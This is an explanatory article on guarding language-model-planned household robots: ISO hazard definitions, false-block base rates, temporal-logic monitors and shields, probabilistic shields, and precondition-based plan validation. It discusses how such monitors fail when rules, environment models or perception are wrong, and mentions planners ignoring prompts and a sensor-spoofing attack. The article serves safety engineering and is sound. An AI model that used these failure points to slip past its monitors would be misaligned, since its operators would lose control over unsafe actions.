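# Formal runtime shields and model judgment for blocking unsafe robot actions

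## Unsafe robot actions and the two ways of blocking them

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language often plan their work with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write out the steps of a task. Most of these plans are harmless, but some would injure a person or break something if the robot followed them. Engineers therefore add a guard, a component that can stop, change or delay an action before the robot carries it out. Some guards check each action against written rules, using methods from formal logic and control engineering. Others use a learned model to assess whether the situation looks dangerous.

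Suppose someone asks a household robot to warm their lunch. The robot plans four steps: open the microwave, put the bowl in, close the door, and switch the microwave on. A fork lies half hidden in the bowl. A stove is next to the microwave, and the person is standing nearby.

Real robots already run this kind of errand, at least in trials. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a humanoid in a model apartment in Wuhan that fetched bread and heated fried chicken in a microwave after a spoken request for breakfast. A first batch of 100 had entered household testing. Wider use is probably some way off, since experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026) expected it to take years.

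### The robot's parts and the places for a guard

A robot's planner turns a request such as "warm my lunch" into steps. The planner is now usually a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and answers in text. It works from a world model, which is the robot's stored description of the objects, places and people around it. The robot keeps this description up to date using its cameras and other sensors. A motion controller then converts each step, such as "put the bowl in", into joint movements, speeds and grip forces.

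*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B et al., 2026) divides the machine in much the same way and adds a feedback loop. After each action the robot observes the result, and the planner can revise the remaining steps. Errors also pass through this loop. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety across the layers of such systems, describes an attacker who feeds false signals to a robot's laser distance sensor. The robot then fails to detect an obstacle, and a reasonable plan ends in a collision.

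A guard can check the user's request, each planned step, or the motor commands. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a clearly unsafe request should never reach the planner, so its system, SafeGate, checks the request first, then checks the plan and monitors its execution. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that constrains motor commands.

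A guard's position determines what information it has. "Warm my lunch" contains nothing dangerous, so a check on the command rightly lets it pass. When the robot proposes to switch the microwave on, a guard on planned steps can check the world model and block the action if the fork is recorded there. At the motors, the same action is just a fingertip pressing a button. The joint speeds and contact forces are all within limits and contain no information about the fork.

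Suppose instead that the person reaches across the counter while the arm is moving. The plan was fine when the guard approved it, and a large model that needs seconds to answer is too slow to help. Only a guard on the motor commands can react in time. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that a filter on physical motion cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given context, while a system that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision.

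### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

Machinery engineers had a vocabulary for danger well before language models reached robots. In ISO 12100, the basic international standard for designing safe machines, ISO (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. Obi and colleagues read these definitions as a chain:

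hazard → hazardous situation → harm

In the kitchen, metal in a running microwave is a fire hazard because it can spark and start a fire. If the robot runs the microwave with metal inside while the person stands beside it, the person is in a hazardous situation. If the fire burns them, that is harm. Under the standard, exposure to a hazard can cause harm immediately or over time. A guard usually prevents the hazardous situation by keeping the robot out of states in which someone is exposed.

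Obi and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Let a plan take the robot through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ (the sequence of states and actions in a run is its trace), and let HS be the set of hazardous situations that someone can foresee for the command, the scene and the person. The command is safe when

for every state sᵢ in the trace and every h in HS, h does not hold in sᵢ.

The condition covers only the situations in HS, so a plan can satisfy it and still lead to a situation that nobody foresaw.

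Robotics researchers tend to use "hazard" more broadly than the ISO 12100 standard does. ISO 12100 excludes damage to property and domestic animals, so a microwave burning out in an empty kitchen would not count as harm. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a test of kitchen robots in simulation, counts states that threaten injury, property damage or loss of resources. The broader sense is more useful for a household robot because its owner will also care about damage to property. In this sense, an action is hazardous if it could injure someone or damage something in the state in which the robot would take it.

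The standard is under revision. A draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds provisions on artificial intelligence and keeps the definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation. It also keeps the exclusion of property, with a note that the same method of risk assessment would work there. (In both versions a "guard" is a physical barrier, such as a casing or a door, and has nothing to do with software.)

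### A written rule and a model's judgment

To stop a robot from microwaving a fork, an engineer using the formal approach writes a rule, "never switch on the microwave with metal inside", in a language precise enough for a program to check it against every action the planner proposes. The set of such rules is the specification. An engineer using model judgment instead gives a VLM the camera image and the proposed step and asks whether the step looks safe. The robot proceeds or stops based on the VLM's answer, which rests on patterns from its training. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues use both methods. They keep the microwave off while metal is inside with a planning rule, and they prompt a model to state whether a hazard is present.

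The rule about metal in the microwave works only because somebody thought of that hazard and wrote it down; an egg in its shell needs another rule. The model needs no such list and may well flag the egg, but it is not guaranteed to detect the fork in the picture and connect it with the microwave. The rule also depends on perception, since some part of the robot must decide from sensor data whether "metal inside" is true, a step roboticists call grounding.

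*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task that suggests how many rules a robot might need to make one lunch. The robot must microwave a plate with a slice of potato on it. The designers list eleven hazards for the scene. Three involve metal: a spoon already in the microwave, a knife on the plate, and a second plate made of metal. The other eight, which the metal rule does not address, include an expired potato, dirty utensils, and the risk that the robot leaves the fridge open or a stove burner on.

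Obi and colleagues see this as the basic weakness of checking against constraints, which finds what the engineer thought of and is "structurally blind to everything else". *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls it infeasible to list every common-sense constraint that a general-purpose robot would need. That claim is strong for open-ended homes but weaker for a robot with a dozen skills in a single known kitchen, where a patient engineer might be able to list most of the constraints.

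Once a rule exists and its terms are correctly grounded in what the robot perceives, the guard blocks the unsafe action every time. An engineer can also inspect and test the rule without having to work out what a neural network has learned. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the choice as one between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement with limited scope. The paper is about systems that converse with people in schools and in therapy, but the trade-off applies to kitchen robots with little change.

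### Misses, false blocks and the base rate

A guard can let a hazardous action through, which is a miss, or stop a safe one, which is a false block. The miss rate is the share of hazardous actions that the guard lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of safe actions that it stops. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot decisions, measures nearly the same pair under the names under-conservatism and over-conservatism. It also counts a needless question to the user about a safe task as over-conservative. Such a question is a deferral, a verdict that asks a person for information or a decision instead of allowing or refusing the action.

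A guard can avoid all misses by blocking every action, or all false blocks by allowing every action, so neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate is enough by itself. Even together, the two rates can mislead because they don't account for how rare hazardous actions are.

Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 (1%) are hazardous. Its guard has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 40%.

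| | Guard stops the action | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 3,960 | 5,940 | 9,900 |
| All actions | 4,055 | 5,945 | 10,000 |

The guard catches 95 of the 100 hazardous actions, but it makes 4,055 blocks to do so, and only about 2% of them are justified. The person in the kitchen sits through roughly 42 needless interruptions for each useful one, which gives them good reason to switch the guard off.

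In general, with p the share of actions that are hazardous, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate,

share of blocks that are justified = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When p is small, the share of blocks that are justified depends mostly on f. Even if a guard caught every hazard, only about 2.5% of its blocks would be justified if its false-block rate stayed at 40%. To raise the share to half while keeping the original miss rate, the designer would have to cut the false-block rate from 40% to just under 1%.

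The same arithmetic applies when interpreting test results. Farag and colleagues, for instance, built their set of single actions from 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, a sensible design for comparing models. On such a set, the guard above would block 475 unsafe actions and 200 safe ones, so about 70% of its blocks would be justified. That share is higher than in the imagined kitchen only because hazards are fifty times as common in the test.

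False blocks also add up over a plan. If the guard blocks 40% of safe steps and its errors are independent, the robot has only a 0.6⁴, or about 13%, chance of completing all four safe steps of warming the lunch without an interruption. Independence is a simplification, since a guard that wrongly treats microwaves as unsafe will block several steps in the same plan, but a 40% rate would make most household tasks tiresome even if the errors are correlated.

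The count leaves out severity. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the table counts a fire and an open cabinet door equally. To account for severity, Farag and colleagues grade their hazards in four steps from low to severe. Five misses in 10,000 actions might be tolerable if they are all open doors, but not if they are all fires.

### Hazards in an action, in a context and in a sequence

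Some actions are dangerous in almost any setting. Obi and colleagues give the example of a command to throw a knife at a person, which no precaution would make acceptable. A guard can refuse such a command before the planner starts, using little more than the wording of the request.

More often the danger comes from the context. Switching on a microwave is usually safe, but not with a fork inside, or a cat, as in a test case from the benchmark *SafeMind* (2025). Huang and colleagues note that "move forward" is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, a robotics professor at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts pouring hot water into a mug with pouring it onto someone's hand. The context can also include facts about a person that a camera can't show. Sinha and colleagues give the example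 of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. To catch these hazards, a guard needs the state of the world at the moment of the action and enough knowledge to tell which parts of it matter.

In other cases, each action is safe on its own, but the order or timing is dangerous. *SafeMind* distinguishes order constraints, which require one action to come before another, such as releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker, from time windows, which require an action within a set interval, such as turning off the stove within two steps. A guard has to store part of the trace to enforce either kind, because the current action and camera image may both look safe.

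There are no sharp boundaries between these kinds. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum according to how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to occur. A blanket on a space heater scores high on both, since recognizing the danger requires knowing what a heater is for and the harm may take a while to appear.

Hazards that develop over time also raise a difficulty that the fork does not. Suppose the robot lights the stove for soup, serves the soup and goes off to tidy the living room with the burner still on. The danger is that the robot never proposed turning the burner off, and a guard cannot block an omission. It can, however, block the step "leave the kitchen" until the burner is off, if it has tracked the burner's state and has a rule against leaving while the burner is on.

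## Temporal-logic monitors and shields

A rule against leaving a burner on has to cover a sequence of the robot's actions, because each action may be safe on its own. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. A program can turn an LTL rule into a monitor, which checks the robot's trace step by step and reports when the robot breaks the rule. If the program also has a model of the environment, it can build a shield, which replaces any action that would leave the robot unable to avoid a violation later.

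### Kitchen rules in LTL

An LTL formula is built from symbols that are true or false at each step of the trace, such as *running* (the microwave is running) and *metal* (there is metal inside it). The logical connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") combine these symbols. Four temporal operators refer to later steps.

| Formula | Name | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true one step later |
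| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q | until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

With these, an engineer can write three rules for the kitchen:

1. The metal rule, G ¬(*running* ∧ *metal*): the microwave never runs with metal inside.
2. The open-ended burner rule, G (*on* → F *off*): whenever the robot switches the burner on, it eventually switches it off.
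3. The deadline rule, G (*on* → (X *off* ∨ XX *off* ∨ XXX *off*)): whenever the robot switches the burner on, it switches it off within three actions.

Here *on* and *off* are true at the step when the robot presses the switch, and XX means "two steps later". Suppose the robot lights the burner at step 0, walks away at step 1, comes back at step 2 and switches the burner off at step 3. This trace satisfies both burner rules. If the robot comes back one step later, the trace breaks the deadline rule but still satisfies the open-ended one.

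"Until" suits rules about order. The formula *closed* U *released* keeps the lid of a pressure cooker closed until the robot has released the pressure. (Strictly, it also demands that the robot release the pressure at some point. Engineers have a weaker "until" for cases where it need not.)

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Of the two burner rules, a guard can enforce only the deadline rule by watching the trace. That rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation happens within a finite number of steps and nothing afterward can repair it. The robot has broken the rule once three actions have passed with the burner still on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a requirement to answer every request within five time units. The metal rule is also a safety property.

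The open-ended burner rule is a liveness property, so no finite beginning of a trace can establish a violation. Even if the soup burned an hour ago, the robot could still switch the burner off at the next step, and the whole trace would then satisfy the rule. A monitor that checks only past steps therefore can't catch a forgotten burner unless the rule includes a deadline.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes in general which rules one program can enforce on another by watching it run. According to Basin and colleagues' (2012) summary of the result, only safety properties can be enforced this way. These properties include access-control rules under which the files a program may open depend on what it has already done.

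The monitors in that analysis can only halt the program. Halting is often adequate for software but can be the wrong response for a robot. If the robot stops in the hall while the burner is on, the burner stays on. A robot's guard also cannot control some of the events it observes, such as a person lighting the stove.

Later work gave monitors more ways to intervene. An edit automaton can suppress a program's actions and insert others, and it can provably enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One technique is to hold back a doubtful action until the rest of the sequence turns out to be acceptable. That works for a bank payment but hardly for a burner, because the monitor would have to delay lighting the burner until it had seen the robot switch it off. Substitution, in which the monitor replaces, for example, "go to the pantry" with "go back to the stove", is more useful for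 robots.

A monitor must also report a verdict before the run ends. Researchers in runtime verification, the study of such monitors, commonly use three verdicts: "violated" if every possible continuation breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation keeps it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the open-ended burner rule, the verdict is always inconclusive. For the deadline rule, it can change to "violated" but never to "satisfied", because the robot could always light the burner again and miss the deadline.

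### From a rule to an automaton

To reach these verdicts, a monitor need not store the whole trace. For any LTL formula that expresses a safety property, known algorithms produce a finite automaton, a small machine that moves from one state to another as it reads each step. The deadline rule needs only five states:

burner off; on with 3 actions left; on with 2 left; on with 1 left; violated.

Switching the burner on moves the automaton from "burner off" to "3 left". Each action other than *off* then lowers the count by one, and the third moves the automaton to "violated", a state it never leaves. If the deadline has not passed, *off* returns it to "burner off".

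Robots already use automata of this kind for purposes other than blocking. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses one to track a robot's progress through an instruction, such as pressing a button and then opening a drawer. A learned model proposes several short movements, a second model predicts what each will achieve, and the robot takes the one likely to bring it closest to completing the instruction. The method worked on a real robot, but because it relies on learned predictions, it doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the instruction.

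### The stove, the hall and the pantry

Suppose the stove, the hall and the pantry lie in a line, with the hall in the middle. In each step, the robot can walk to a neighboring place, wait, or, if it is at the stove, press the burner switch. The deadline rule applies.

The robot lights the burner, walks to the hall and proposes to walk on to the pantry. The walk to the hall used one of its three actions, so walking to the pantry would leave it with one. It would then need three to walk back to the hall, walk to the stove and press the switch.

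The monitor's verdict is still "inconclusive" after the robot has reached the pantry, because the trace would satisfy the rule if the next action were *off*. The rule doesn't specify where the switch is or how far away the pantry is. The monitor reports a violation only after the robot's third action, when the robot is back in the hall and the burner is still on. An engineer could make the monitor block any third action other than *off*, but the robot cannot press the switch from the pantry, so it would stand there while the burner stayed on.

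A shield adds the missing information about the kitchen. To build one, a program combines the automaton for the rule with a model of the environment, here the map of three places and the actions possible in each. The combination, called a product, has one state for every pair of a place and an automaton state. Leaving aside "violated", this gives 3 × 4 = 12 states. The program then works backward from the violation:

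1. It marks as lost every state from which all available actions lead to a violation. With one action left, these are the hall and the pantry, since the robot cannot press the switch from either.
2. It marks every state from which all actions lead to a violation or to a lost state. This adds the pantry with two actions left, where the robot can wait or walk to the hall but will have only one action left in either case.
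3. It repeats the search until it finds no new lost states. Here the next round adds nothing.

The three states with the burner off are all safe, since the robot can simply leave it off. The other nine are as follows.

| Robot's place, burner on | 3 actions left | 2 actions left | 1 action left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | safe | safe | safe |
| Hall | safe | safe | lost |
| Pantry | safe | lost | lost |

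The shield allows an action only if it leads to a safe state. When the robot proposes going to the hall, the shield allows it because the robot would move from "stove, 3 left" to "hall, 2 left", which is safe. Going on to the pantry would lead to "pantry, 1 left", which is unsafe, so the shield blocks it. The shield would also block waiting in the hall, so the robot can only walk back to the stove. There, the robot has one action left, and the shield allows only switching the burner off. A shield can therefore deal with an omission, since the robot has to switch off the burner even if the planner never proposes it.

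Only the robot moves in this kitchen. If other things can happen, the program treats the problem as a game between the robot and an environment that always makes the worst move for the robot. A state is then lost if, whatever the robot does, some response from the environment leads to a violation or to another lost state. The remaining states are called the winning region.

Suppose a person can step into a doorway and delay the robot by one step, at most once while the burner is on. If the robot is in the hall with two actions left, it can no longer be sure of switching off the burner in time, because the person might delay its walk back. The shield therefore keeps the robot at the stove until the burner is off. If the rule allowed four actions, the shield could again let the robot visit the hall before switching off the burner.

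Könighofer and colleagues note that the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the product. The product grows quickly, since every object that can be in two positions doubles the number of states. Current methods handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones. Engineers therefore leave out details that are irrelevant to the rules. The kitchen model needs the robot's position and the burner's setting but not the contents of the pantry.

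### Shields before and after the agent

Much of the work on shields comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes shields by solving a game like the one above. Its example is a 100-liter hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters a second, up to 1 liter a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The product has 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters.

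A shield can be placed before or after the agent. A shield before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield after the agent checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

For a robot with a language-model planner, it seems better to place the shield after the planner. A shield there works with an already trained planner, and the planner needs no information about the shield. An engineer could also put the list of safe actions in the planner's prompt, which might reduce the number of blocked proposals. A check after the planner would still be necessary, because a language model can ignore its prompt.

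Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next. The shield can still block safe actions in a real kitchen. If the model allows a person to stand in the doorway at the worst moment, the shield will keep the robot at the stove even when nobody is there.

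In their experiments, the shields took seconds to compute. A simulated car that learned to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 2018 conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded agent in a small maze game modeled on Pac-Man cleared the board from the first episode. The researchers could model these small worlds almost completely, so the results show that the method works as designed but are only weak evidence of how well it would work in homes.

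### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that plans for the worst case blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely that is. In a busy kitchen, it might block most useful actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) use probabilities instead of the worst case. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a given probability.

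For each action a, a program computes val(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. Let opt be the smallest of these values in the current state. The shield allows a when

δ · val(a) ≤ opt,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action carries a risk of 2%, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%.

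If some action carries no risk, opt is 0, and the shield blocks every action that carries any risk unless δ is exactly 0. Waiting at the stove to switch off the burner may carry no risk, for example. The shield is then as strict as a worst-case shield, and it is more permissive only where every available action carries some risk.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the agent must avoid moving ghosts, and on a simulated warehouse with forklifts. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited run the probability of a violation often reaches one and errors in the model accumulate. With one ghost on a small board, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. The benefit was smaller on larger boards, where the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 40% with two ghosts and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts, the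 agent won no games either way, although the shield improved its average score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent. Computing the shield for the largest board took between five and six hours on one processor core.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent whose total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, so it can take a certain risky action only once. A probabilistic shield checks whether the agent could stay within the limit by acting safely from now on. It does not count risks the agent has already survived, so it allows the risky action at every step, and the agent can exceed its limit. Similarly, a kitchen robot that runs a 1% risk on each of 100 errands has a 63% chance of at least one violation, if the risks are independent.

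Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep every agent within a total risk limit and leave alone every agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Their proof uses an example that amounts to a coin toss sending the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a disastrous one. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is not. The shield sees only the room the agent is in. If it allows the disastrous action in both rooms, it lets the second agent exceed the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

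Heck and colleagues then build shields that do guarantee the total limit but block some acceptable behavior. One version starts strict and becomes more permissive as it processes records of past runs. For a household robot, the total matters most, so this guarantee seems worth some extra false blocks.

### SafeTap, a shield for a walking robot

None of these agents took instructions in ordinary language. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) puts a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. A person types commands such as "trot slowly and turn left", or a second language model plans them. The first model translates each command into 17 bits that encode which feet are on the ground now and which will be next, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery level and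 any outside disturbance.

The rules refer to these fields directly. The robot may not exceed speed level 3 on slippery ground, gallop on steep slopes, or jump when its battery is low. Another rule requires it to return to a walk at some point after a disturbance, but sets no deadline, so no finite test can show a violation.

A program computes the shield in advance, so during the run the robot only looks up the next state in a table and, if necessary, computes a replacement action. This took 0.095 milliseconds per step on average, a negligible half a percent or so of the 20 milliseconds available. Rodríguez and Sánchez report 3.58 milliseconds for the language model, which is surprisingly fast for a model that usually needs a second or more to answer. The figure may spread one call over many steps.

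They ran 480 simulations of 1,000 steps for each way of giving commands and counted violations of the rules.

| Source of commands | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model that receives explanations of the shield's corrections | 356 | 0 |

Another language model generated the explanations. In longer runs, they reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by about 59%, which is useful because each correction interrupts the robot's task. The planner still repeated some unsafe proposals, so the robot still needed the shield.

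The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look, because Rodríguez and Sánchez counted violations of the same rules that the shield enforces, using the same simulated readings that it received. The simulator also satisfied the shield's assumptions about the environment, such as that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. Under these conditions, any violation would have meant a programming error. Counting falls would be more informative, but the paper reports instability only for the runs without a shield.

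The shield also slowed the robot. In a separate test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", average speed fell by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08. The average intervention rate was about 7%. If that means 7% of steps, the shield intervened roughly 11,000 times in a test where the unshielded robot committed 123 violations. The shield may have acted well before most violations would have occurred, or the two counts may use different units. The difference matters because a household robot that corrected itself unnecessarily on 7% of its steps would be slow and irritating.

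### The guarantee and its four premises

The guarantee that a worst-case shield offers is a conditional statement:

The robot never breaks the rules if the rules match what their author meant, the environment model covers everything that can happen, the robot reads every symbol correctly, and a safe action always exists.

The proof can be flawless and the kitchen can still catch fire if any of the four premises is false.

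**The guarantee assumes that the rules match their author's intent.** The deadline rule counts actions, but its author presumably cared about elapsed time. If the planner crashes while the robot is in the hall, the robot takes no further actions, the count stops at two, and the burner stays on all night without violating the rule. A rule that counted seconds would be closer to that intent. The guarantee also covers only written rules, so this shield would let the robot put a fork in the microwave because no rule forbids it.

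**The model covers everything that can happen.** Alshiekh and colleagues build this premise into the game. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the robot wins, whatever happens afterward. Their proof therefore shows that the robot can break a rule only after the environment has departed from the model. In the kitchen without people, the shield lets the robot walk to the hall. If someone then blocks the doorway as the robot returns, the robot misses the deadline even though the shield has worked as designed.

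**The shield's guarantee assumes that the robot reads every symbol correctly.** Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a robot out of every state labeled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Published tests often leave this problem out. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the submarine game Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen images, but the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A kitchen robot has no simulator to read from, and if its camera shows a lit burner as off, the shield will let the robot walk to the pantry.

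**A safe action may not exist.** Suppose a person lights the burner while the robot is in a cellar beyond the pantry. The robot needs four actions to switch the burner off but has time for only three. If the model includes this possibility, the shield will keep the robot out of the cellar, and if the robot starts there, no shield can guarantee safety. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements in such cases, for example by accepting a small risk. If the robot still reaches a state where safety can't be guaranteed, they suggest a fallback, such as taking the least dangerous action available or a fixed action like braking or landing. Braking would not help the robot in the cellar, so it would do better to ask the person to switch the burner off.

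## Precondition checks on planned actions

Checking only the robot's proposed plan takes much less computation than using a shield, which has to account for every state the robot might reach. A program checks whether the conditions for starting each action in the plan will hold when the robot gets to it.

### Preconditions for success and for safety

The method dates from 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built the planning program STRIPS. They described each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action starts, and its effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. Most later planning languages use the same scheme, including the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) of 1998. An engineer might describe the robot's four actions like this:

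| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | door closed | door open |
| Put the bowl in | door open, bowl on the counter | bowl inside the microwave |
| Close the door | door open | door closed |
| Switch on | door closed | microwave running |

All of these preconditions must hold for an action to succeed. The robot can't put the bowl through a closed door, and a microwave won't start with its door open. "No metal inside" is a safety precondition, and the microwave will still start if it is violated. A planner can therefore satisfy every precondition in the table and still cause a fire by running the microwave with a fork inside.

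*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) formally distinguishes executable plans from safe ones. Let a plan consist of actions a₁, …, aₙ, and let s₀, …, sₙ be the states it passes through. The plan is executable if the preconditions of each aᵢ hold in the state before it, sᵢ₋₁. It is safe if the sequence of states satisfies a separate set of constraints, such as "tighten the first nut before the second". By these definitions, the fork plan is unsafe even though it is executable and reaches its goal.

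Xu and colleagues also trained a small language model on plans written without safety constraints, then tested it on 200 problems that each had one. Of the roughly 35 plans that reached the goal, 80% broke the constraint. Because the problems were built so that the ordinary plan would break the constraint, this figure does not measure how often plans do so in everyday tasks. When the model was trained on plans that kept such constraints, the share that broke them fell to 0.8%.

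### Validating the lunch plan

A program can test a plan without moving the robot. It starts from a description of the current state and checks the first action's preconditions. If they hold, it updates the description with the action's effects and checks the next action. Planning researchers call this plan validation.

Suppose the engineer has made "no metal inside" a precondition for switching on, and the world model records a metal fork in the bowl. The program also needs a rule that anything in the bowl moves with it.

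| Step | Action | Conditions checked | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | door closed, bowl on the counter, fork in the bowl |
| 1 | Open the door | door closed: true | door open, bowl on the counter, fork in the bowl |
| 2 | Put the bowl in | door open: true; bowl on the counter: true | door open, bowl and fork inside |
| 3 | Close the door | door open: true | door closed, bowl and fork inside |
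| 4 | Switch on | door closed: true; no metal inside: false | plan rejected |

The plan fails at step 4, before the robot has touched anything. The program can return the failed condition to the planner, which might then add a step to take the fork out.

Without the safety precondition, all four steps pass. The guard in *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) has this limitation. In about 250 lines of code, it checks a plan in the same way and stops at the first failed precondition. It tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. Its rules concern whether an action can succeed. For example, the robot needs an empty hand to pick something up.

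In a household simulator, the guard blocked 206 actions. The share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points for a planner with no checks of its own, and by less for planners that already had more structure. Bui and colleagues call the guard a safety monitor, which seems to overstate what it does. Its state doesn't record what objects are made of, so it would let the robot switch on the microwave with the fork inside.

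They also recovered 14 of the 16 rules automatically from records of which actions had worked in which states. That method is unlikely to find the rule against microwaving metal, because a microwave with a fork inside still switches on.

Now suppose the food hides the fork from the camera. The description of the starting state no longer mentions a fork, and planning programs usually treat any fact missing from the description as false, so "no metal inside" counts as true at step 4. The same plan passes under the same rules, and the robot switches on the microwave with the fork in it.

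Tests in simulation can easily miss this problem. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that a check on a simulator's state may use quantities that a robot could not observe. The simulator's state includes the fork, for example, even when food covers it completely.

The engineer could instead require that someone has checked the bowl for metal. This would stop the robot from microwaving the hidden fork, but it would also delay all other lunches until the robot had searched the food or asked a person.

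### Checking the whole plan or each step

A guard can check the whole plan before the robot starts, or check each action just before the robot takes it. Suppose the robot plans to lift a pot of boiling pasta off the stove, carry it to the sink and pour out the water, but a cutting board covers the sink. A guard that checks one step at a time approves the lifting and carrying, then blocks the pouring, which leaves the robot holding the boiling pot. A guard that checks the whole plan rejects it while the pot is still on the stove.

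Checking a whole plan can also catch some violations in advance, as a shield does. If the plan is to light the burner, visit the pantry and come back to switch it off, the program can count the actions and reject the plan under the deadline rule before the robot lights the burner. The check is fast because it examines one possible future instead of all of them, but it covers only the actions in the plan. If the plan ends at the pantry because the planner will work out the rest later, the program finds no violation.

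A plan approved in advance can still fail because the later states are predictions, which assume that every action has its listed effects and that nobody interferes. Xu and colleagues ran 60 planning trials for a real robot arm that stacked blocks, and their checker accepted 36 of the plans. Nine of those 36 still failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or the stack grew beyond the arm's reach. In the kitchen, someone might drop a teaspoon into the bowl while the robot is opening the door.

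It therefore seems best to check the whole plan first and then check each action again with fresh sensor data. Checking the logic is fast, and Bui and colleagues measured 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Keeping the world model up to date takes more work. When a step fails in their system, the program reconstructs the current state by simulating the steps completed so far, though this simulated history would not include the teaspoon. The planner then rewrites only the unfinished part of the current subtask, which took 1.18 model calls on average, compared with roughly three to four for planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan.

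*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. The review ranks safety across whole plans among the most important open problems.

### Hazards that preconditions can express

Preconditions are best suited to hazards that depend on context, such as the fork. They catch these hazards only if the world model records the relevant fact and somebody has written the condition, and no list of preconditions covers every hazard. Preconditions also work for actions that are dangerous almost anywhere, such as throwing a knife at a person, but they add little because a guard can refuse the command from its wording.

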